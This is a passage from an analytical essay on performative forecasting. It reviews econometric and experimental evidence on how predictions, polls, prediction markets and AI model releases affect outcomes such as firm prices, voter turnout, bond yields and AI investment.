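So far, the problem has been news that the analyst can't see. In machine learning she often can see it, because the news is the data that went into the model. For example, a bank whose model predicts defaults from income, age and debts has all of that data on file. This might seem to remove the problem.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, proved that the effect of a prediction can't be identified from observed outcomes when the data fully determine the prediction. Most models always give the same prediction for the same data, so a bank using one never sees two identical applicants with different predictions. The same problem arises in our example if the forecaster's error *n* is always zero. The forecast *f* then equals the news *s*, and the outcome is *y* = 1.2*s* + *e*.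 The news might have an effect of 1.0 and the forecast 0.2, or the news might have an effect of 1.2 and the forecast none. Both descriptions fit equally well, however many outcomes the analyst collects.

Separating a prediction's effect from the information behind it may not matter while a bank keeps the same model, but it does when the bank changes models. Suppose each additional point in a prediction moves the outcome by 0.2 points. If a new model's prediction for an applicant is 10 points higher than the old one's, the outcome will shift by 2 points, and a bank that learned only from its old records won't expect the shift.

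Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three situations in which the effect can be recovered, provided that the organisation has kept a record of its predictions.

The first is random noise, which some organisations add to predictions before releasing them, to protect the privacy of the people in the data. The noise serves as an instrument because it gives similar people different predictions, so comparing their outcomes shows the effect of the prediction. The results apply only to predictions within the range that the noise produced. A lender would have a hard time adding noise on purpose, since it would mean setting interest rates at random, which regulators don't currently allow.

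The second is a model that is more complicated than the world. Imagine that income, *x*, affects repayment in a straight line, but that the model's prediction also contains a curve, *x* + *x*². If the direct effect of income is 1 and that of the prediction 0.2, the outcome is

*y* = *x* + 0.2(*x* + *x*²) = 1.2*x* + 0.2*x*²

If income's own effect is a straight line, all of the curve must come from the prediction, which gives an effect of 0.2. But if income's effect is slightly curved, the analyst will wrongly attribute that curve to the prediction too. Modern models are often more complicated than the relationships they describe, so the straight-line assumption commonly holds, but it is hard to check with the same data.

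The third is a prediction that comes in categories. A bank that sorts applicants into "safe" and "risky" treats two people just on either side of the line very differently, although they are almost the same. If the one labeled safe is 5 percentage points more likely to repay, the label probably caused the difference. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It reveals the effect only for people near the line. To extend it to everyone else, the analyst has to assume that the label has the same effect on everyone.

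Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these results on US census income records, to which they added simulated effects of predictions. Under each of the three favourable conditions, a model that used the old predictions as an input could forecast what would happen under a new model, while one that ignored them became less accurate as the simulated effect grew. When none of the conditions held, including the old predictions made the forecasts less accurate. Even when one does hold, they recommend relying on such estimates only for small changes to a model.

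These results suit a bank or a website that makes thousands of predictions about separate people, because they assume that each prediction affects only the person it concerns. A public forecast of AI progress reaches everybody at once, and there is only one AI industry in which to observe the result. The method might work better for studying the separate decisions that people make in response to a forecast. For example, if many funders each released money once a published probability passed a threshold they had set, researchers could compare funders whose thresholds were just below the published figure with those whose thresholds were just above it.

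The same condition applies to banks and the IMF. Researchers can measure a forecast's effect only if forecasts differ for some reason other than what the forecasters know. If everyone published the best possible forecast, researchers would have nothing to compare. The table lists the source of such differences in each study design and how each design tends to fail.

| Design | What the analyst must assume | Typical failure |
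|---|---|---|
| Simple regression, or a test of which came first | The forecast contains no news about the outcome | The forecaster knew something |
| Regression that controls for news | The analyst has measured all the relevant news accurately | Much of the bias survives a small error in the measure |
| Instrument: mission chiefs' optimism | Chiefs' postings are unrelated to countries' prospects, and chiefs matter only through their forecasts | An optimistic chief also gives looser advice |
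| Instrument: mutual-fund withdrawals | Hypothetical sales move prices but contain no news about the company | The measure includes the share's own return |
| Change in volatility | Only the unrelated variation changes in size, and people respond in the same way throughout | News and noise grow together, or a crisis changes the response |
| Narrow time window | Nothing else happens in the window, and the announcement reveals nothing about the outcome | The announcement is itself news |
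| Random noise in recorded predictions | The noise is unrelated to people's circumstances | It covers too narrow a range of predictions |
| Model more complicated than the world | The direct effect of the data has a simpler shape than the model | The direct effect is complicated too |
| Threshold in recorded predictions | People just above and just below the line are alike | The result doesn't hold far from the line |

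## What do experiments show about people who are given a forecast?

The research designs in the previous section depend on finding forecasts that differ by accident, but an experimenter can create such differences. She asks people what they expect, shows a forecast to some of them, chosen at random, asks everyone again, and later compares what the two groups did. Because of the random choice, the groups have the same other news on average, so a large difference in their later behaviour can be attributed to the forecast.

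Researchers can measure how far a forecast moved people's beliefs by asking about those beliefs before and after they see it. Suppose the forecast raises companies' expectations of AI progress by 5 points, and those companies then increase their AI budgets by 1 point more than the comparison group. Each 1-point rise in expectations has added 0.2 points to the budget. If the companies had ignored the forecast and kept the same expectations, their unchanged budgets wouldn't show whether expectations affect spending.

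### Italian firms and inflation

The Bank of Italy surveys firms with at least 50 employees every quarter. Since 2012 it has told a random group of them the latest inflation rate before asking what inflation they expect, while the other firms answer without seeing it. Seeing the rate changes the firms' forecasts, even though it describes past inflation and isn't itself a forecast.

*Inflation Expectations and Firm Decisions* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ropele, 2020) used this feature of the survey to measure what firms do when they expect more inflation. The firms raised their own prices and sought more credit, but they reduced their employment and capital. Their expectation of higher inflation was therefore self-fulfilling for their own prices. When the central bank's interest rate was already near its lower limit, firms raised prices by more and no longer cut employment.

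The survey gave the treated firms new figures repeatedly, which helps with a common weakness of information experiments. If it had given them only one figure, the other firms would probably soon have read it in a newspaper, and the two groups' beliefs would have converged before any firm had time to change its hiring plans.

In a follow-up, *Inflation Expectations and Corporate Borrowing Decisions* (2022), Ropele, Gorodnichenko and Coibion found that higher inflation expectations left firms' overall demand for loans unchanged. Firms moved from long-term loans to short-term ones, which cost them more. Some also took out new long-term loans to repay old ones, because they expected interest rates to rise. So a forecast can change the kind of loans companies take out without changing how much they borrow. An AI forecast that lengthened or shortened the loans behind data centres wouldn't necessarily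 lead to more data centres.

Even with random selection, we can attribute the job cuts to expected inflation only if the figure affected firms solely through their inflation forecasts. Some managers may also have taken high inflation as a sign of a weak economy and cut jobs for that reason. A published AI timeline could have similar side effects, since a manager who reads that AI will soon do most office work may change her view of her customers and competitors as well as of the technology.

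### Voters who already knew the result

Time zones in France once created a natural experiment in which only some voters could see a forecast before voting. Until 2005, French citizens in territories west of the mainland, such as Martinique and French Polynesia, were still voting in presidential elections when television channels announced the projected result. These projections, based on exit polls and early counts, were typically within 0.3 percentage points of each candidate's final share. A reform then moved voting in the western territories to Saturday, the day before the mainland voted.

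*Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) compared these territories with French territories further east, which had always voted before the result was known. Between the 2002 and 2007 elections, average turnout rose from 46% to 65% in the west and from 55% to 64% in the east. The western increase was about 10 points larger on these rounded figures and 11 points larger in the main estimate, so knowing the result had apparently stopped about one in nine registered voters from voting. Other versions of the calculation give 6 to 18 points.

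An unrelated change in the western territories could have produced the same pattern. To check, Morton and colleagues made the same comparison for parliamentary elections, in which each district chooses its own representative, so the mainland result doesn't decide the local contest. The estimate was 4 points, with a standard error of 5. That is compatible with no effect, as they had hoped, but also with some other influence that accounts for part of the 11 points.

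Belgian and Swiss media, which French law doesn't bind, published exit polls before voting ended in the second round of France's 2017 presidential election. A more recent study, *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections*, also found that turnout fell afterwards, by an estimated 3 to 4 points. The effect may be smaller than in earlier research because voters had to look for the news on foreign websites.

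Voters in the western territories reacted strongly to a forecast, even though their reaction could hardly affect the outcome. They made up about 1.5% of the French electorate, so an 11-point fall in their turnout lowered national turnout by less than 0.2 points. In most of the elections, they couldn't have changed the result even if they had all voted for the same candidate.

### Why forecasts can help the leader or hurt her

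A forecast that one candidate will win could bring her more votes (a bandwagon effect) or make her supporters stay at home (complacency). A standard model of voting shows how both can happen. A person votes if

*P* × *B* + *D* > *C*

where *P* is the chance that her vote decides the election, *B* is what she gains if her candidate wins, *D* is the satisfaction of voting and *C* is the cost of doing so, such as an hour in a queue. A one-sided forecast lowers *P* for everyone, including the trailing candidate's supporters, who may give up. But some people enjoy backing a winner, which raises *D* for those who vote for the leader. Others may infer from her popularity that she is the better candidate and switch to her. Fewer people may then vote while the leader's share grows.

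Morton and colleagues report both effects. Before the reform, candidates with a larger lead on the mainland also had a larger lead in the western territories. After it, the relationship reversed. This is much weaker evidence than the result for turnout. The later estimate rests on two rounds in each of two elections, and it implies that each extra point of lead on the mainland lowered the candidate's lead in the west by about 4 points. No plausible theory of voting predicts a reversal that large, and it may only reflect who was running in 2007 and 2012. It is also impossible to tell from the data whether voters switched candidates or the leader's supporters became more likely to vote.

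Complacency has better experimental support. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, ran a game in which 1,171 Americans joined one of two teams for five simulated elections. Each player started with $15, could pay $1 to vote, and won or lost $2 depending on the team's result. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a projected vote share and a probability of winning, both chosen at random. When the probability was 40 points away from even, voting fell by about 7 percentage points. The drop was similar whether the player's team was ahead or behind.

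The projected vote share had no detectable effect, although the estimate was imprecise. The estimated effect of one extra point of vote share was about the same as that of one extra point of probability, but vote shares ranged only from 40% to 60%, so the experiment was less likely to detect an effect.

A separate experiment by Westwood and colleagues suggests why probabilities have more influence. They told 4,151 people about an imaginary Senate race and described the same state of the race in different ways. On average, people who read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote expected her to get 56.5%, while people who read that she had an 87% chance of winning expected her to get 64.6%. Among people who saw only a probability, which ranged from 13% to 87%, nearly 9% gave a vote share within one point of it, apparently because they had confused the two numbers. Similarly, a forecast that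 an AI system has an 87% chance of passing some test by 2030 might lead readers to overestimate how capable it will be.

Which side a forecast helps in a real election depends on who sees it, so the game doesn't show which side would benefit. Suppose 1,000 people plan to vote, 510 for the leader and 490 for her rival, and a forecast leads 7% of those who see it to stay home. The leader still wins by about 474 votes to 456 if everyone sees it, but she loses by about 474 to 490 if only her supporters do. Westwood and colleagues found that American websites with probability forecasts had a mostly left-leaning audience in 2016, and they suggest that complacency among Hillary Clinton's supporters may have mattered in the closest states. However, they didn't observe those voters' decisions, and a player who can save a dollar by not voting in an online game has fewer reasons to vote than a citizen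 does.

People also have to notice a forecast before they can react to it. Westwood and colleagues describe earlier field experiments in which voters received polls showing a close race. The polls raised turnout among people the researchers reached by telephone, but had no detectable effect when sent on postcards, which many recipients may never have read.

Evidence on whether polls change people's opinions is mixed. In *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?* (2014), Rothschild and Malhotra randomly assigned Americans to see different levels of public support for three policies. The polls influenced people's own views, but by different amounts for different policies. In another experiment, described in LSE's *The problem of feedback loops* (2018), people who saw a poll ended up with much the same opinions as people who didn't. Among those who saw a poll about vaccination, people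 who changed their estimate of public support also tended to move towards the majority view. That comparison isn't randomized, because people chose whether to believe the poll.

If an AI developer reads that rivals will soon reach some goal, it faces a choice like the voter's. It may join a race that now looks winnable, or decide its own effort won't matter.

### Random bets on a prediction market

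Bets placed at random can move a market's odds even though they contain no news about the event. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) did this on Manifold, a website where people bet with play money that they could convert into donations to charity. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to have their price pushed up by 5 percentage points, pushed down by 5 points, or left alone. Many of the markets concerned AI and the speed of its development, so the experiment moved some public forecasts of AI progress at random.

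The bets opened a gap of 10 points between the markets they had pushed up and those they had pushed down. If traders had known the right price and acted on it, the gap would have closed quickly. It closed slowly and only in part:

| Time after the bets | Remaining gap | Share of the original gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 75% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 69% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 56% |

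Rasooly and Rozzi explain this with a model in which traders learn from the price. A trader who thinks an event has a 50% chance and sees a price of 55% can bet against the price, which pushes it back down. She can also conclude that other traders know something she doesn't and raise her own estimate. The more traders learn from the price, the longer an arbitrary bet affects it. One forecast can therefore influence the next without any change in the event itself.

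The distortion faded faster in markets whose question also appeared on the forecasting platform Metaculus, which gave traders another source of information. In those markets, 47% of the gap disappeared within a week, compared with 23% in other markets, though this difference is only marginally significant. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, 37% of the gap disappeared within a week.

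These were small markets, with 27 traders on average at the time of the bet, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would have cost more than about $2 to move by 5 points. On a large exchange, the same distortion would cost far more and might not last as long. In an earlier experiment at a racetrack, where many people bet on similar events every day, the effect of random bets vanished within about 20 minutes. But charitable incentives don't seem to explain the result. When Manifold briefly offered markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test in 110 of them, at an average cost of about $16 a bet. Prices again moved part of the way back, and the gap remained when the test ended about a week later.

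The experiment was designed to measure how bets affect prices, not how prices affect events. Its closest evidence on events comes from the 46 markets that had closed by day 60, because a closed market's price is usually near 0% or 100% and so indicates whether the event happened. Events were about 9 percentage points more likely to happen in markets that had been pushed up than in markets that had been pushed down, but the standard error was 18 points, so the true effect could be large, zero or negative.

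Detecting a small effect would take a much bigger experiment. Suppose *b* is 0.1, so that a lasting gap of 10 points in the price changes the probability of the event by 1 point. If the events were otherwise as uncertain as coin tosses, researchers would need about 39,000 markets in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. They would also need markets that people outside the website follow.

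### Markets in which forecasts make the price

In a laboratory, researchers can observe the whole loop from forecast to outcome, because they can build a market in which the forecasts determine the price. The economist Cars Hommes and three co-authors published an experiment of this kind in 2009. Groups of six people predicted the next price for 50 rounds and earned more when they were more accurate. Nobody traded. A computer set the price from the group's average forecast, *f*, and added a small random disturbance. Some groups had positive feedback and others negative:

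price = (20/21) × (*f* + 3) or price = (20/21) × (123 − *f*)

The feedback coefficient is about 0.95 in one formula and −0.95 in the other. The self-consistent forecast is 60 in both. Positive feedback resembles a share market, where investors who expect a high price buy shares, which raises the price, while negative feedback resembles the farm market described earlier.

Prices settled close to 60 after a few rounds when feedback was negative. When it was positive, most groups' prices rose and fell in long waves and could stay far from 60, while the six forecasters in each group agreed closely with one another.

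The size of people's mistakes explains the difference better than the theory of repeated correction does. If everyone had simply predicted the last price, the distance from 60 would have shrunk by about 5% a round in both markets, so repeated correction can't explain why they differed. Suppose everyone predicts 70. With positive feedback the price is 69.5, so each forecaster is wrong by only half a point and has little reason to reconsider. With negative feedback the price is 50.5, and everyone can see from an error of almost 20 points that 70 was far too high. Forecasters in the positive market could also do well by following a trend, which kept the trend going.

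So forecasters can be accurate, agree with each other and still keep a price far from where it would otherwise settle. If AI shares behave like the positive market, small forecast errors are poor evidence that investors have valued the companies correctly. The experiment can't show whether AI shares behave that way, because Hommes and his co-authors set the feedback coefficient themselves and measured how people learn once it is set.

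### From one company to a whole industry

The Italian design would also suit forecasts of AI progress. A researcher could ask several hundred companies when they expect AI to reach some stated capability, show half of them a forecast with an earlier date, and compare the two groups' spending on chips and data centres a year or two later. The experiment in the first section, in which an AI system "predicted" whether people would take one box or two, instead tested how people respond to forecasts of their own choices.

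Even a perfect experiment on companies wouldn't measure the feedback coefficient for the industry. Suppose ten developers compete for 1,000 chips, and chipmakers can't produce any more. Five of the developers see an optimistic forecast, order more and end up with 120 chips each, which leaves 80 each for the other five. The experimenter compares the two groups and concludes that the forecast gained each developer 40 chips. But the industry still has 1,000 chips, and if all ten developers had seen the forecast, each would have had 100, the same as if none had.

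The error can also go the other way. Let each company's spending depend on the forecast it sees, *f*, and on the average spending of all companies, *Y*:

spending = *a* + *d*·*f* + *g*·*Y*

The experiment measures *d*. Both groups face the same *Y*, so its effect disappears when the researcher subtracts one group's spending from the other's. If everyone sees the same forecast, *Y* changes too. Average spending then has to satisfy *Y* = *a* + *d*·*f* + *g*·*Y*, and solving for *Y* gives the feedback coefficient for the industry:

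*b* = *d* / (1 − *g*)

This holds as long as *g* is below 1. The table shows the result when the experiment finds an effect of 0.2.

| How companies affect one another | *g* | Effect in the experiment | Effect on the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' spending prompts more spending | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| No influence | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rivals' spending raises costs | −1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The fixed supply of chips is the extreme case, in which the effect on the industry is zero whatever the experiment's result. AI companies probably face both a competitive race, which would make *g* positive, and shortages of chips, power or credit, which would make it negative.

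A small experiment also can't include the reactions of governments and central banks. The European Central Bank won't respond if a few hundred Italian firms raise their prices because they expect inflation, but it would probably raise interest rates if every firm in the euro area did so. Inflation would then rise by less than the survey suggests.

Economists sometimes deal with these problems by giving information to whole towns or regions and comparing them with places that didn't receive it. The comparison then includes the effects local firms have on one another. But AI developers buy chips from the same few suppliers and raise money from many of the same investors, so a forecast shown to half of them would also change conditions for the other half.

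## Do market expectations of AI move investment in it?

A forecast of AI progress can affect investment through financial markets only if news about AI changes prices, such as share prices or bond interest rates, and those price changes lead companies to spend more or less on AI. Economists have mostly studied these two effects separately, and they have much better evidence for the first.

### Bond yields around model releases

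Interest rates on government bonds can reflect expectations about AI, even though the bonds' payments don't depend on any AI company's profits, because the rates reflect how much people want money in the future. If investors expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer a higher interest rate after inflation. The same is true if investors think AI might kill everyone, because their savings would then be useless. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a paper first posted in 2023.

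Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how US government bond yields (the yearly returns bonds offer at their current prices) moved around the release of major AI models. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released such a model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models, and lasted for about six weeks after it.

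Other news moves bond yields every day, and many of the releases came close together, since 16 of the 30 dates were in 2025. Andrews and Farboodi therefore estimated the average change on each day before and after a release, allowing for days that fell near several releases, and added these changes up. They then ran two tests of how often chance alone would produce a total that large.

The permutation test replaces the real release dates with random trading days from the same years, 5,000 times. It assumes that, within a year, releases come at random times. The time-shift test keeps the real dates and shifts the whole record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It allows for one laboratory's release prompting another's, but it assumes that changes in yields follow the same pattern throughout. It also needs many months of later data, so it leaves out releases after 7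 July 2025.

Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases into good and bad news about the speed of AI progress, using the median Metaculus forecast of when the first general AI system would arrive. They counted a release as good news if that date moved earlier in the weeks around it, and as bad news if the date moved later. The table gives the *p*-values, the probabilities of a change at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields. The *p*-values are adjusted because the study tested many bonds at once.

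| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | Time shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Good news | Time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Bad news | Time shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter window and for good news, and weak elsewhere. A low *p*-value for one group and a high one for another doesn't by itself show that the groups differ, so a separate test of the link with Metaculus is more informative. Across the 30 releases, yields tended to fall more when the Metaculus forecast date moved further forward. For ten-year bonds, the correlation was 0.50 in the shorter window and 0.15 in the longer one.

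With so few releases, one unusual week could skew the results. GPT-4 and the first Claude model both came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and a banking scare can lead investors to buy government bonds, which lowers yields. The results were similar when Andrews and Farboodi left out any single date. When they left out some combinations of two or three dates, yields still fell, but the fall was no longer statistically significant.

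The study suggests that bond investors respond to news about AI, such as a model release. It doesn't show that they would respond to a published forecast that contained no news.

### Why yields might fall

Chow and colleagues' argument implies that yields should rise if good news about AI makes investors expect faster growth. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around the releases of new chatbots. In the simplest economic model, this means that each release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the first reading would lower expected annual growth by about 1.5 points. That is a very large fall to attribute to new chatbots, and Andrews and Farboodi describe some of the model's assumptions as implausible.

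Other economists have proposed explanations in which yields fall even though investors expect AI to raise growth. Maresca proposes that AI shifts wealth towards people who own shares, while people who mainly hold safe bonds may expect lower wages and so save more. In Caballero's model, the owners of AI grow richer and save more of their wealth. Kung and two co-authors suggest that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. The evidence for this last explanation is weak, because the price of insurance against a US government default mostly didn't change around the releases.

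The fall in interest rates is also evidence against a large and immediate rise in planned investment. If a new model convinced companies to build many more data centres, they would need to borrow more, which should push rates up. This may have happened, but if so, something else outweighed its effect on rates.

None of these explanations accounts for why yields fell after good news but didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" news wasn't really bad. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the good-news releases and still rose by 0.5 points around the others.

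In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) studied 47 models, of which 23 were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify them. Yields fell by roughly ten basis points around the typical closed release, as in the earlier study, but rose by about the same amount around the typical open release. When he combined the two groups, the effect was close to zero.

Metaculus forecasts moved similarly around both kinds of release, so investors' views about the speed of AI progress can't easily explain why yields moved in opposite directions. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the forecast date forward and releases that pushed it back. Andrews and Farboodi's result is stronger when they split releases this way, and similar when they add Meta and DeepSeek, two developers of open-weight models. The two studies use different sets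 of releases, and neither includes many.

Björkegren raises the possibility that the release of an open-weight model leads many companies to borrow money for equipment, because any company can run the model on its own computers. That borrowing would push yields up. The gains from a closed model might go mainly to the company that owns it. But he is more confident that yields moved differently around the two kinds of release than that they rose around open ones, and he doesn't rule out that the release dates coincided with other market news.

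Long-term yields therefore probably respond to AI releases, but economists don't know which beliefs are changing, and the total effect over many releases could be zero.

### What a lower yield saves

Even if yields do fall, AI companies may save little, because chips lose value so fast that interest is a small part of the cost of owning them. The yearly cost of owning equipment is roughly the cost of the money tied up in it plus the value it loses. Suppose a company pays 6% a year for its money and its chips lose 20% of their value a year. Owning the chips then costs 26% of their price each year. If the company's financing cost falls by 0.1 percentage points, the total falls to 25.9%, a saving of 0.4%. For a building that loses 3% of its value a year, the same change lowers the total from 9% to 8.9%, a saving of 1.1%.

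The amounts are also small compared with AI budgets. If Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had paid 0.1 percentage points less interest on the $218 billion of bonds they issued in the first nine months of 2026, they would have saved $218 million a year, or about 0.1% of four of these companies' capital spending in the third quarter alone.

A series of falls in yields could matter more. According to Björkegren, an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study implied that the releases of 2023 and 2024 together left long-term yields 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been. In the example, a fall of that size would cut the yearly cost of chips by about 6% and of buildings by about 17%. If open-weight releases pushed yields back up, most of that saving would disappear.

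AI companies also pay more than the government to borrow, and the difference can change. Yields on bonds from financially sound companies fell around the good-news releases too, but those figures cover companies of every kind, and lenders might still charge AI companies more as their debts grow. There is also no clear sign that the releases made it cheaper to raise money by selling shares. Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent movement in the S&P 500 or shares of the chipmaker Nvidia, although share prices vary so much that the study could have missed a modest effect.

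The effect on AI investment also depends on why yields fall. If wealthy owners are saving more, AI companies can borrow cheaply and their customers are no worse off. If people expect to be poorer, AI companies can borrow just as cheaply, but there is less demand for what their data centres produce.

### The DeepSeek sell-off

Share prices have sometimes moved sharply after a claim about AI. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17%, which reduced the company's value by $592.7 billion, a record one-day loss for a Wall Street stock according to the Reuters journalists Carew, Cooper and Banerjee. The cause was DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had launched a free AI assistant and said it cost a fraction of what its rivals cost. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, attributes the sell-off to the company's latest models, V3 and R1.

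DeepSeek had launched the assistant the week before, so investors already had some time to study its claims. By Monday, however, the assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store, so public attention may have mattered as much as new information. Gulf Today's *DeepSeek's AI model jolts global tech firms as Nvidia loses nearly $600b* (2025) reports that Nvidia's shares were up nearly 6% in Frankfurt the next day, which would recover about 5 of the 17 percentage points lost.

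Nvidia's share price fell because investors feared that developers would buy fewer chips if they could build equally good models with fewer. The fall was not a forecast of slower AI progress, since a given budget buys more progress when each model needs fewer chips. Cheaper AI could also attract enough new customers that developers would need more chips.

There is little sign that the largest buyers cut back. Meta was still planning to raise its AI spending nine months later, and the 84% rise in spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta came after that. They might have spent even more without the sell-off. But a fall in Nvidia's share price takes no money from the companies that buy its chips, so it was unlikely to change their budgets unless they also changed their minds about AI.

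### The Citrini scenario

The second episode began on Sunday 22 February 2026, when Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written with Alap Shah. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) describes it as a 7,000-word hypothetical scenario dated June 2028. In it, AI agents have replaced large numbers of office workers, who can no longer afford to spend as they did. The authors said clearly that it was not a prediction, as DePorre (2026) noted the day after publication.

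Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that one Monday's fall of more than 800 points in the Dow Jones index "may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". IBM lost 13% that day, and the software companies Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9%.

If the fictional scenario did move the market, the episode resembles the newspaper misprint in the first section. The scenario made an argument about the future but reported no new test results or sales, so any effect would have come mostly from its publication. According to Small, shares in many of the companies it named fell sharply, which supports the idea that investors were reacting to it. But Citrini presumably named those companies because they looked vulnerable to AI, so other news about AI would have hurt them too.

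There was plenty of other news. TheStreet Pro also blamed uncertainty over US tariffs, though it blamed fears about AI more. Earlier that month, an essay by the AI executive Matt Shumer had warned office workers about their jobs and drawn 85 million views (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic was also promoting its AI tools for modernising programs in COBOL, an old computer language that many banks still use. These tools threatened companies that earn money from maintaining such systems, including IBM.

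In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) designed an event study of Anthropic's announcements. It compares the shares of 24 companies, including IBM, with those of seven large software and infrastructure companies. One of its main windows is the three trading days centred on Tuesday 24 February. That includes the Monday of the Citrini sell-off, so the study can't separate the effect of Anthropic's tools from that of the Citrini essay. A half-hour window wouldn't help much, because the essay came out when the market was closed and investors read it over a day or more. By Thursday, they could also read a rebuttal from the trading firm Citadel Securities (Lichtenberg, 2026).

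The effect on investment in AI is even less clear. In the scenario, AI works extremely well, so an investor who believed it might sell IBM and buy shares in a chipmaker. The 84% rise in spending runs from before the essay to after it, so the essay didn't stop the build-out, but nobody can tell from that figure whether it slowed the build-out slightly or sped it up.

### From prices to budgets

The feedback coefficient depends heavily on the strength of the second link, from prices to investment. Suppose a forecast brings the expected date of some AI capability forward by 12 months and raises the market value of AI capital by 10% for a year. Companies would enlarge their capital by 3.8% in one version of Caballero's numerical example and by 29% in the other. On the earlier assumptions about computing power, the capability would then arrive 0.3 or 1.9 months sooner, giving a feedback coefficient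 of about 0.02 or 0.16. Both responses come from invented examples, so choosing between them requires data.

In *Expectations and Investment*, Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer (2016) used a Duke University survey of chief financial officers. The officers' expectations of their companies' earnings growth helped explain both planned and actual investment, even after allowing for the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of its capital. So a company's internal forecasts may affect its investment in ways that its share price doesn't capture.

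The same study found that the finance chiefs' errors were predictable from past earnings, which suggests that they expected recent trends to continue for longer than they did. An AI company's managers might make the same mistake after a few very good quarters. But this pattern doesn't show that a change in expectations would by itself change investment. A large order, for example, will raise a finance chief's earnings forecast and also require the company to have a larger factory. Even the predictable errors don't isolate the effect of optimism, because high past earnings also give a company more cash to invest.

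A more recent study starts from share prices and covers the AI boom itself. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, measured how closely each US company's shares follow the growth of AI use. Their data on AI use come from OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to hundreds of AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI traffic. They combined the weekly growth in the amount of text processed, in spending and in the number of users into a single index, *F*. For each company they then fitted

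*r* = *α* + *β*·*F* + *m*·*r*ₘ + *e*

over 26 weeks, where *r* is the weekly return on the company's shares above the risk-free rate, *r*ₘ is the same for the whole market, and *e* is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient *β* is the company's AI beta. It is high if the shares tend to beat the market's usual influence on them in weeks when AI use grows quickly.

Borri and colleagues took each company's beta from late September 2025 and looked at its capital expenditure over the next three financial quarters, compared with the same quarters a year earlier. A beta one standard deviation higher went with about 9.6% more capital expenditure. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 5% to 15%. The estimate compares companies in the same industry, using 49 industries, and allows for nine other characteristics:

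- the company's size, sales growth and research spending as a share of sales
- its return on assets, and whether it made a loss
- its book value relative to its market value
- its shares' past return, their volatility and their sensitivity to the whole market

It also includes a second beta, which measures how the shares respond to the use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools). This second beta had no significant relationship with capital expenditure once the regression included the first.

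The association looks solid, but it probably reflects, at least in part, business opportunities that came before any change in price. For example, two makers of electrical transformers could be the same size and equally profitable, but one sells to data centres and the other to housebuilders. The first company's shares rise in weeks when AI use surges, so it has a high AI beta. When data-centre orders double, it builds a second factory. Its beta predicted the investment, but the company would have built the factory even if the stock exchange had been closed all year. The controls don't remove this problem, because the two companies are in the same industry and have similar accounts.

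Borri and colleagues check for the same danger in their main results, which concern job advertisements, by testing whether companies with high and low exposure to agents already differed in the months before a major product release. Their estimates for capital expenditure cover only the period after the release, so they don't show whether companies with a high AI beta had already started to invest faster. The study also found no significant link between the AI beta and research spending after including the controls. This fits the transformer story better than the explanation that high share prices made funds easier to raise, because easier funding might have increased research spending too.

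The 9.6% is also not an estimate of how much companies invest when their shares rise by a given amount. A beta measures how a share price moves with AI use and doesn't directly measure how high the price is. The spending figures include everything from office furniture to lorries, at more than 1,300 companies, most of which don't build AI. The study therefore can't be used to distinguish between the two responses in Caballero's examples. The best earlier attempt to isolate the effect of a share price used forced sales by mutual funds, but it was about takeovers and its measure was flawed. There is no credible causal estimate of the second link for AI.

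### A test of both links

A researcher could test both links together, from forecasts to share prices and from share prices to investment, by choosing at random which forecasts to publish. Suppose an analyst writes a separate forecast of AI-related demand for each of several thousand companies that supply chips, power equipment or cooling systems. She publishes a random half of the forecasts and withholds the rest. She would then compare the two groups' share prices over the following weeks and their investment over the following two years.

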